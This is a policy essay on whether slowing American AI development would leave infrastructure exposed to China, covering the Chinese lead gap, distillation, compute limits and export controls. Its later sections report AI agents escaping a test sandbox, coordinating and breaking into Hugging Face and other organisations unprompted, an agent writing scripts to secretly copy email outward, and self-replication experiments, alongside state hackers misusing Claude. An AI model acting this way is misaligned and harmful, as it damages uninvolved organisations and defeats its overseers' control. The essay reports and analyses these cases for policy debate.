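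Having the best AI might help a country deter attacks by letting it prepare retaliation faster. Hackers normally need months or years to prepare an attack on a power grid, so a country that hasn't prepared in advance can't quickly retaliate in kind. An AI that cut this to days would make the threat of retaliation more believable. But the United States would struggle to prove to China that it had such an AI. Revealing the flaws it planned to use would lead China to fix them, but China might not believe the threat without such evidence.

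According to Stanford FSI, Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, argued in a lecture at Stanford that deterrence has already failed. She pointed to the malware that China has hidden in infrastructure in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, which she thinks is meant to deter other countries from intervening in a war over Taiwan. Ferren and colleagues also think deterrence has failed. But both judgements concern break-ins, and fear of retaliation may be one reason China is not known to have gone further.

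The American lead in AI did not deter the July attacks on water systems, which officials suspected Iran of carrying out. If Iran was responsible, the attacks are only modest evidence that such a lead fails to deter adversaries, because Iran was already at war with the United States and had less to lose than China would.

AI may even make deterrence harder. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions, so a government could plausibly blame its own attack on an AI that was out of control. The United States would then have to decide whether to retaliate without knowing if anyone had ordered the attack. Retaliation also doesn't deter an AI agent that really is out of control, or a criminal gang that nobody can find.

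Relying on retaliation can also take attention away from repairs. The Trump administration has emphasised hitting back at hackers while reducing CISA's budget and staff, according to CFR's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*. American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* explains that the government has also reversed nearly a quarter of the reforms it had made on the advice of a 2020 commission on cyberattacks, though many of the reversed reforms concerned disinformation. If a lead in AI protects infrastructure mainly by giving people time to make repairs, these cuts waste part of that time.

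### What protects infrastructure without a lead?

Engineers can make some disasters impossible even for an intruder who controls every computer in the plant. Idaho National Laboratory, which wrecked the diesel generator in the 2007 test, developed a method for this called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Andrew Bochman and Sarah Freeman describe it in *Countering Cyber Sabotage* (2021). It has four steps:

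1. Decide which few failures would be catastrophic for the organisation.
2. Map the equipment, people and suppliers that those failures would involve.
3. Work out how an attacker could cause each one.
4. Change the plant so that the attack cannot succeed, or so that staff can recover quickly.

Suppose hackers could burst a city's main water pipe by closing a valve while the pumps are running. The water company could search its software for flaws indefinitely, or it could fit a mechanical relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The relief valve contains no software, so even a highly capable AI model could not hack it. This protects the pipe, but the hackers could still cut off the water by switching off the pumps.

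The company can keep the water flowing only if its staff can run the pumps by hand, as the staff in Braham did. In 2019, after the Ukrainian power cuts, Congress passed a law requiring national laboratories to study simpler, non-digital controls for the most important parts of the grid. Manual controls cost money every year because someone has to maintain them and staff have to practise using them.

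Ferren and colleagues recommend a broader programme in *The Cyber Gap*, with four parts:

- The government should require large technology companies to share information about threats, and put sensors on the operational technology that runs important plants.
- American hackers and courts should disrupt more Chinese operations, and Washington should prepare sanctions and export controls to raise the price of further attacks.
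- Vendors should be legally liable for selling insecure products, and critical industries should have to meet minimum security standards. Defenders should also use AI to harden software before attackers can exploit it.
- The government should rebuild its own staff and budget for this work, because the other measures depend on it.

Only the use of AI to harden software depends directly on having good models. Ferren and colleagues admit that even the whole programme would not keep China out. They aim to make attacks more expensive and to stop one break-in from spreading to thousands of other victims, which is realistic and directly relevant to the risk of a lasting national failure.

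Programmers can also remove code that outsiders have no reason to reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. One was OpenSSH, which administrators everywhere use to control computers remotely. In response, its developers put about 20 per cent of the code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. This reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in that code, including any that a future model might find.

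AI can help with much of this work even during a pause in training, because existing models would keep working. Anthropic said in May that many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Its business customers used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

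A pause might also free skilled people. In late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). These employees are protecting Anthropic's own models, so utilities such as water plants gain only indirectly. But a government could pay some of the people freed by a pause to help utilities directly.

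### Do these defences go out of date?

Supporters of continued development reply, with good reason, that defences become outdated as attackers improve. Firefox is their best example. Soon after Anthropic's researchers had searched it with Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 more flaws. If an enemy had got Mythos Preview first, a defender relying on the older model would have missed most of the flaws the enemy could find. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise calls for defences that constantly look for new weaknesses and repair them quickly.

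How much this matters depends on the kind of defence. A search for flaws in the code can become outdated within months. Removing unnecessary code lasts longer, because a later model cannot exploit code that is gone. A relief valve on a pipe may last for decades. Engineers would still have to review the plant from time to time, because a smarter attacker might find another way to damage the pipe, but they would not have to start again with every new model.

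Defenders need models about as good as the attackers' to keep up, but they don't necessarily need better ones if they can make repairs quickly. If China published a stronger model while American companies were pausing, American defenders could download it on the same day as everyone else. They would lose their head start, but they could still use the model to find flaws.

It would be much worse if the Chinese army had a far stronger model and kept it secret. American utilities could still run their pumps by hand and rely on their relief valves, but they would have no comparable way to find the flaws the army was using. This is a good reason not to fall far behind China, but a weaker reason to develop AI as fast as possible while ahead, especially if utilities have not yet repaired the flaws that the last model found.

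## If the United States slowed down, would China take the lead?

China probably would not take the lead if the slowdown lasted a few months, or if it cut American computing power by no more than half. Its best models are about seven months behind, and its laboratories rely on American chips and models to stay that close. The United States could lose its lead if it made a much deeper cut and left it in place for years while China kept going.

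### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put China four to nine months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. Only American models have topped that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Chris McGuire put the gap at six to eight months in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. David Sacks put it at six to nine months, up from the three to six he gave after DeepSeek's breakthrough in 2025 (Fox Business, *China closes gap in AI model development*).

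Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 seems to contradict all of these. It concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But this figure compares scores, and Chinese models can be close in score while still being many months behind. On one well-known language test, the American lead fell from 17.5 per cent at the end of 2023 to 0.3 per cent in 2024, yet Epoch has never found Chinese models less than four months behind.

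The estimated gap also depends on the test. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only the hacking ability of open-weight models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* names two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested V4 Pro on a wider range of subjects and placed it about eight months behind. DeepSeek had claimed V4 Pro was roughly level with the American models of the day. CAISI found this nearly true in mathematics but not in hacking, software or abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Developers can prepare a model for well-known tests, so private tests like CAISI's are better evidence. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, though an independent index showed it holding steady.

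These figures are imprecise because Epoch's scores have a margin of error of about three points. The best American score rose by 28 points between March 2023 and November 2025, a little under one point a month, so a three-point error in one model's score equals more than three months of progress. The seven-month average is more reliable than the gap for any one model.

These estimates also count from the day a company released its model. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs sooner. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months, which puts the real lead at about nine months. The adjustment would shrink or reverse if Chinese laboratories started withholding their best models, as Anthropic suspected in May. Outsiders would then have to guess how good China's best model was.

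Finally, the seven-month gap is backward-looking, because it compares today's best Chinese model with an American model from seven months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 is more interested in how long one country takes to develop the abilities another already has. Nobody knows yet how long China will take to match the newest American model, and it could be much more than seven months if Chinese laboratories lost the help they now get.

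### What Chinese laboratories gain by following

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk instead uses the cycling term "drafting", which means saving energy by riding close behind a rival. Both comparisons apply to more than distillation.

Distillation lets Chinese laboratories avoid much of the most compute-intensive part of training. American companies now use more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts a hard problem many times and learns from the successful attempts. A laboratory that is behind can instead train its model on the successful answers from a stronger one. One small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples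 from DeepSeek's most powerful model. Because both models were Chinese, the result shows that distillation works but not how much China gains from American models.

Chinese companies certainly use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it disclosed in February. In its September report, it attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies. About 13 million of the February exchanges came from one company, MiniMax, which concentrated on getting Claude to write software over many steps. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied this skill more than any other and is closest to the United States in it. It is also the skill most useful for hacking.

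American companies are now trying to stop this distillation. They hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. Anthropic says its measures have cut the harvest by 90 to 99 per cent so far, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. A company can't easily hide everything, since a model that edits a customer's software has to show the customer the edits. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese researchers, many with ties to the army or the defence industry, are also working on distillation that escapes detection.

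Chinese laboratories gain in other ways too. American companies pay high prices for the newest training data and practice problems, but suppliers often sell the same material for much less a few months later. Researchers publish their methods or talk about them at parties in San Francisco, and spies can steal the ones they keep secret.

80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers have relabelled banned chips with an invented brand, but renting is the biggest channel. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026)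 report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Still, Chinese laboratories also do original work. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they did not fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far. More than half the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin. A slowdown in America would deprive Chinese laboratories of new American models to distill, but they would keep their own engineers and ideas.

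### What would a cut in compute cost?

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps China. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate starts from America's sixteen-to-one advantage in compute, which already counts what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead. The Institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

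These figures allow a rough calculation of what a slowdown would cost. Suppose that each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and G is the number of months that China gains by distillation:

lead = 3.25 × log₂(R) − G

| American compute | R | Lead from compute alone | Lead if China still gains 6.5 months | Lead if China gains back half |
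|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 | 9.75 months | about 3 months | about 5 months |
| Quartered | 4 | 6.5 months | none | about 3 months |

The United States could therefore halve its compute and stay ahead in both cases. If it quartered its compute, it would either keep a lead of about three months or lose it. The more hopeful column is probably more accurate for deep cuts, because a laboratory can't gain 6.5 months by copying a rival that is only one month ahead. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models would also lengthen the lead somewhat in every case.

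The table shows the eventual size of the lead. American laboratories would not lose three months on the day of the cut, because they would still have the models they had already trained.

Earlier figures from the same think tank imply that compute adds more to the lead. In August, Fist and colleagues put the American compute advantage at about ten to one and the lead at about eight months, and cited an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. The lead would then be about 15 months, and a ten-to-one advantage is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling would add about 4.5 months. If China still gained seven months from distillation, halving American compute would leave a lead of about 3.5 months, and quartering it would put China about a month ahead.

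Several assumptions could be wrong. How much China gains from distillation is hard to measure, as War on the Rocks points out, because other things help China at the same time. China's own compute may also grow. If it doubled while America's halved, America's compute relative to China's would fall to a quarter of what it was. The cut must also reduce the compute used to develop new models. If a company gave up half its chips, but only ones it had been using to serve customers, it could train its next model as fast as before.

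The biggest uncertainty is how much AI will speed up AI research. Fist and colleagues think that full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, because chips or data could become the bottleneck. But they also consider a worse case, in which jumps as large as the one that came with Mythos happen weekly or even daily. The first laboratory to reach full automation could then pull ahead quickly, and giving up 3.25 months of lead would do far more harm than it does now. Chinese laboratories are automating their research as well. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to CNAS (2026).

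### Less compute, less automation or later release?

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes several ways the American government could slow its own companies without waiting for China. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies would use all their compute to run existing models for customers. The paper treats this as a stopgap until the government can enforce something more flexible.

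One such option is a lasting limit on the compute that companies use to make models more capable. Companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for capabilities. The proposal assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would, for an effective total of 10 per cent. Outside auditors would check how companies used their chips.

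Limiting development to 10 per cent of compute would be at least a fivefold cut, because leading American companies now use over 50 per cent of their compute to develop models rather than serve customers. If each halving of compute sets them back 3.25 months, the total delay would eventually be about 7.5 months. That is more than their present lead if China still gained 6.5 months from distillation. If China gained only half as much from distillation, the United States would keep a lead of a little under three months. A limit this strict makes sense for a short time, or if China slows down too.

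AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States, but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because Chinese laboratories would have no new American models or methods to learn from. During that year, the United States could watch China's progress and speed up again if China was about to overtake it.

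The government could instead limit how much AI helps with AI research, for example by letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow American laboratories most if AI was about to accelerate research sharply, which is when slowing down might matter most. If America's real lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, researchers in both countries would have AI assistants of about the same quality. If the lead is only seven months, Chinese researchers would have slightly better ones. But American laboratories would keep their chips and still have far more compute, so the rule should reduce the lead less than a fivefold cut in compute would, though nobody has tested it.

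Delaying release would hurt the American lead the least, since Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for something to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that a delay would probably preserve the real lead and might widen it. But it would do little about accidents inside the laboratory, and utilities would lose time for repairs unless they got the model early.

Delaying releases would also make China look closer than it was. If American companies held their models for six more months and Chinese companies kept to their schedule, a measure based on public release dates could show the lead shrinking from seven months to one. Politicians might then demand that the companies hurry, even if the real lead had not changed.

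### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown can argue that China would continue to progress anyway, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. At ten times a year, a laboratory with a sixteenth of America's compute could match an American model about 14 months later. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a much faster rate for laboratories that are catching up, which would shorten the wait to about eight months. A commenter thought even 16 to 26 times a year was probably too high. Those rates would make the wait ten to twelve months.

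If Chinese laboratories are finding most of these improvements themselves, their gains would continue when America slowed down. Whether they are is perhaps the most important disagreement about unilateral pacing. ChinaTalk doubts that laboratories with less compute would discover better methods faster, since American laboratories can run more experiments and also learn from Chinese discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers several ways for laboratories with little compute to keep up, and finds that they would have a chance of overtaking the leaders only if they improved their algorithms and data faster than the leaders did. That would be hard for China, but a long American slowdown would make it easier.

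China could also get more chips, or make better use of those it has. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for Tencent, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years. He points to China's electricity and infrastructure, but says advanced chip production still holds it back, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*. China has a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. A slowdown lasting years could delay them until then.

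Beijing could act sooner by pooling the chips that Chinese companies now use separately. A project that combined the compute of four equal laboratories would have four times as much as each had alone, which is worth 6.5 months by the calculation above. Even then, several American technology companies would each have more compute than all their Chinese competitors combined.

The remaining objection is that even a small lead may matter a great deal. Suppose a model could automate AI research and make progress ten times faster. A country that had such a model three months before its rival would make two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, in those three months. It would be reckless to risk coming second to gain only a few months for safety work.

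This objection is strong against cutting compute by half or more for a long time. The three-month lead that might remain is no larger than the error in measuring a single model, so the American government couldn't be sure that it was still ahead. It could speed up again, as AI Futures Project suggests, but only if it noticed in time that China was catching up, and it might get no warning of a secret Chinese model. The objection is much weaker against a delay in release or a pause of a few weeks. The same uncertainty means that even going at full speed can't guarantee that the United States stays ahead, especially if China can steal the leading model.

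### Keeping the lead without speed

The United States can also protect its lead by slowing China, mainly through export controls. Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. But American laboratories have only about ten times as much to use as China does, because China can buy, smuggle and rent so many chips, and can sometimes have them made abroad through front companies.

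If China had to rely on its own chip production, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from ten to at least 50. At 3.25 months per doubling of the ratio, this would add about 7.5 months to the American lead, more than the United States would lose by cutting its own compute to a quarter. The US government could not achieve all of this, since it cannot take back chips that are already in China. But it could end much of China's chip renting fairly quickly, because the rented chips are in other countries.

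Enforcement has worked before. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Chip controls also make distillation less useful, because small models learn less than large ones from a powerful teacher model, and China needs chips to train large models. Fist and colleagues think controls on chips and distillation could, in the best case, extend the US lead to more than two years.

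Some of the most vocal advocates of faster AI development have opposed export controls on chips. As AI czar, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His argument is serious, though it also suits his business. Beijing seems to agree about the effect, since it tried to protect its own chip industry by telling Chinese companies to hold off on buying Nvidia's H200.

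Export controls have other limits. Rostoum argues in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* that the United States cannot win just by restricting China and must also invest more in its own talent, compute and infrastructure. Hindustan Times warns that American laboratories may come to regret cutting off Chinese ones, because the Chinese laboratories would have to find another way to advance. If the United States slowed down and relied on export controls, it would need to keep monitoring whether China was building an AI industry that no longer depended on the United States.

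ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* adds that export controls have more effect on China's AI industry as a whole than on any single training run. This matters for infrastructure because the Chinese army might need only one very good hacking model. Such a model can be cheap to run, as AISI's test on a hardened network showed, so a chip shortage would not stop China from using one it already had.

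China might also get such a model by stealing it. Fist and colleagues believe that well-resourced state hackers can already steal the trained parameters of American models, and that AI companies cannot stop them. The research organisation RAND estimates that a small, highly secure data centre would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept, and a larger version $277 million to $345 million. AI Futures Project thinks slowing development while rushing to improve security could leave America further ahead, because companies would be better protected before they built the models most worth stealing.

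## Does continued development create the danger it is meant to prevent?

Continued development has already created, to some extent, the danger it is meant to prevent. Chinese hackers have used an American model to break into companies and government agencies, and in July 2026 American AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Neither incident is known to have cut off anyone's power or water. Whether continued development adds more danger than it removes depends on quantities that nobody has measured, above all the chance of a much worse accident.

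American progress in AI can threaten American infrastructure in three ways. Adversaries can misuse the models that companies sell, the models can leak, and AI agents can attack real systems without being told to.

### Adversaries as customers

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into "a handful" of them.

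Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of breaking into systems and sorting through what the hackers stole. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But Claude also made things up, reporting stolen passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

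Many security researchers were unconvinced. Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would help defenders recognise the attackers (heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St Gallen, found the 90 per cent figure hard to believe and thought that existing tools could have saved the hackers a similar amount of work (Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Most of the experts in that article agreed that even partial automation would make espionage easier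 and allow more of it.

The figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much harm Claude added. Measuring that would require knowing how many of the 30 organisations the same hackers could have entered without Claude. They already had ordinary hacking tools, and China had its own AI models. They chose an American model even though its maker could watch them use it, which suggests that they found it better or more convenient than a Chinese one.

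The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 had adopted it, from state services to lone individuals. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the charging current of electric cars in customers' homes. This claim is the closest any of these cases came to involving a power grid.

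Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, which have extra safeguards. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects.

In its 2025 report on a hacking campaign, Anthropic asked why anyone should continue to develop and release models that hackers can misuse in this way. It answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and said it had used Claude heavily to analyse the campaign. This is a good reason to give defenders access to models, but a weaker reason to build the next one quickly, because Anthropic did the analysis with a model it already had.

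Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. It used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

Still, having adversaries use American models has one advantage. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* points out that Anthropic could discover and stop the Chinese group only because the group was using a proprietary model. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have been watching them. As open-weight models improve, fewer hackers will need to risk being caught by using a proprietary one.

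### Leaks

Members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026). They used a contractor's access and built simple websites with the model. Anthropic found no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

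The forum members' access did no known harm, but it is a bad sign for the infrastructure argument. If a few enthusiasts could use America's most closely guarded hacking model on its first day, a foreign intelligence service might gain access too. But the forum members could only use the model on someone else's computers, and Anthropic could cut them off. A government that stole the trained parameters could run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards.

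In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) doubts that any country can keep its advances to itself, citing two incidents from 2023. Meta's LLaMA model leaked online that March, and developers soon built many other models from it. A hacker also stole details of OpenAI's internal work.

Theft can turn a lead into a disadvantage. In the earlier example, an American model is due in January and China would match it in July. If Chinese spies steal the model in February, American defenders have one month to prepare instead of six, and China has the weapon five months sooner than it could have built one. A laboratory that can't protect its models may therefore speed up the country it is racing against.

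China often doesn't need to steal anything, because open-weight models have lately matched the hacking skills of the best closed ones within four to seven months. The price of a given ability also falls quickly. By Abiri's figures, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about a tenth of that two years later. So criminals may be able to afford a frontier ability a few years after it first appears. Stopping American development would delay this but not end it, since Chinese laboratories would continue to publish their own models.

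### Attacks that nobody ordered

The July attack on Hugging Face began as an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI switched off the models' usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents running in separate spaces found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

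The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. They also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't notice anything unusual until 19 July. The agents exposed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said they had not affected customer data or interrupted the service, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

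Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their reconstruction suggests that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Agents with that aim have no obvious reason to shut down a power station, but they attacked Hugging Face without any hostility toward it, because they expected to find something useful there.

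The conditions were unusual. Safeguards were missing, and a person who spoke to Business Standard said one of the three models was misaligned and had not gone through some of the usual training. Ordinary users could not have bought that model. But a company has to test a new model's hacking abilities to know how dangerous it is, so each new generation brings more tests like this one.

Other companies have had similar accidents. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in July and August. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations since April during misconfigured tests, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The AI race also put at risk a server belonging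 to the Australian government, which had taken no part in it. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files and wrote files to the internal server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026).

AISI has tried to measure how often this happens. In one study, its agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, as Cross also reports. Another study simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or suppliers they trust, as NotPetya did in 2017. An early version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

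OpenAI's filters against hacking were off in that test, so the rates are little evidence of what ordinary customers would see. The figures count completed attacks, and the older model may have tried and failed more often, so the increase may come from greater skill rather than a greater tendency to break rules. Greater skill would still be bad for a water company, because only successful attacks harm it.

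California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026)). The total depends largely on what counts as losing control. A United Nations panel uses the term only when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. By that standard, some of the reported incidents are closer to ordinary disobedience. In one that OpenAI disclosed in November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

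Companies could prevent some of these accidents without slowing down, for example by running tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet. That would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face. But agents are useful mostly because they can work on real systems, so customers can't isolate them in the same way. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

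An optimist could say the tests worked because they revealed a serious problem while the damage was still small. One of the investigators partly agrees. A post by that investigator on the blog Planned Obsolescence calls the attack a major warning shot, but adds that it might be the last one. A warning is useful only if companies have time to act on it before they finish the next model.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

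Amodei imagines agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack but much more capable. By his timetable, a swarm of them could become able to take over the internet with a botnet between March and September 2027. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that later swarms could do more.

The tests described earlier make the growth in capability plausible. The misalignment is less certain to stay the same, because companies have been working on it since July. Even very capable agents would also have to overcome some practical problems.

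The experts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* mostly considered a takeover unlikely. Vishal Misra of Columbia University noted that the internet consists of many networks and millions of routers, with different manufacturers and operating systems, so there is "no central switch to flip". John Thickstun of Cornell University added that AI agents would need enormous computing power, which depends on scarce chips.

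In October, Anthropic answered the second objection with experiments described in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). It used models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which need much less computing power than larger ones. The models could already do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to new machines, and they spread across a simplified test network. Anthropic thinks such a model could get the computing power it needs by hijacking many cheap household devices.

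But the models struggled to complete the whole process reliably, and a simplified network has little of the variety that Misra thinks protects real networks. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, detected "vendor exaggeration" and said running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried and, like Dubber and Lazar, thought such a program could be hard to shut down.

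The evidence for a takeover of the entire internet is therefore thin, but a large botnet that is hard to remove is much more plausible. Simple programs have built large botnets before. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet, which consisted largely of hijacked cameras and home routers, made Twitter, Netflix and other sites hard to reach for several hours. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an event need not involve the whole internet "to be a disaster".

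A botnet of household devices could reach equipment that a utility had carelessly connected to the internet, such as the pump controllers that hackers attacked in July. It could also overwhelm the phone and internet services that repair crews need, but it would not control a power station's breakers. Such an accident could plausibly cause a local or regional outage, but Amodei's warning gives no more reason to expect weeks without power across a whole country than the record of human hacking does.

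### Does racing make everyone less safe?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it rests on three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Getting to the frontier first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

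Abiri thinks all three are false. AI advances spread within months, and good rules can help innovation by giving companies and investors more certainty. He also argues that racing without rules reduces security. In the near term it makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, later it helps small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it pushes countries to deploy systems they can't control. Since every government reasons the same way, they all drop their safeguards and become more vulnerable.

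His evidence for the first point is weaker than it looks. He relies on the gap between American and Chinese test scores, which had fallen to 1.7 per cent on one ranking by February 2025, but such scores understate the lead. Even so, a seven-month lead is short, so his conclusion largely holds. On the second point, he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental rules. Those studies have little bearing on a limit on computing power, whose whole purpose is to slow development. His article is therefore a better argument for safety rules than for pacing.

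Abiri concedes that giving up oversight for a year might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure. America does not have a year's lead, and many utilities would need longer to make repairs. But this concession makes his case depend on how much defenders can do with the lead, and a government that repaired its power grids quickly would have a good answer to it.

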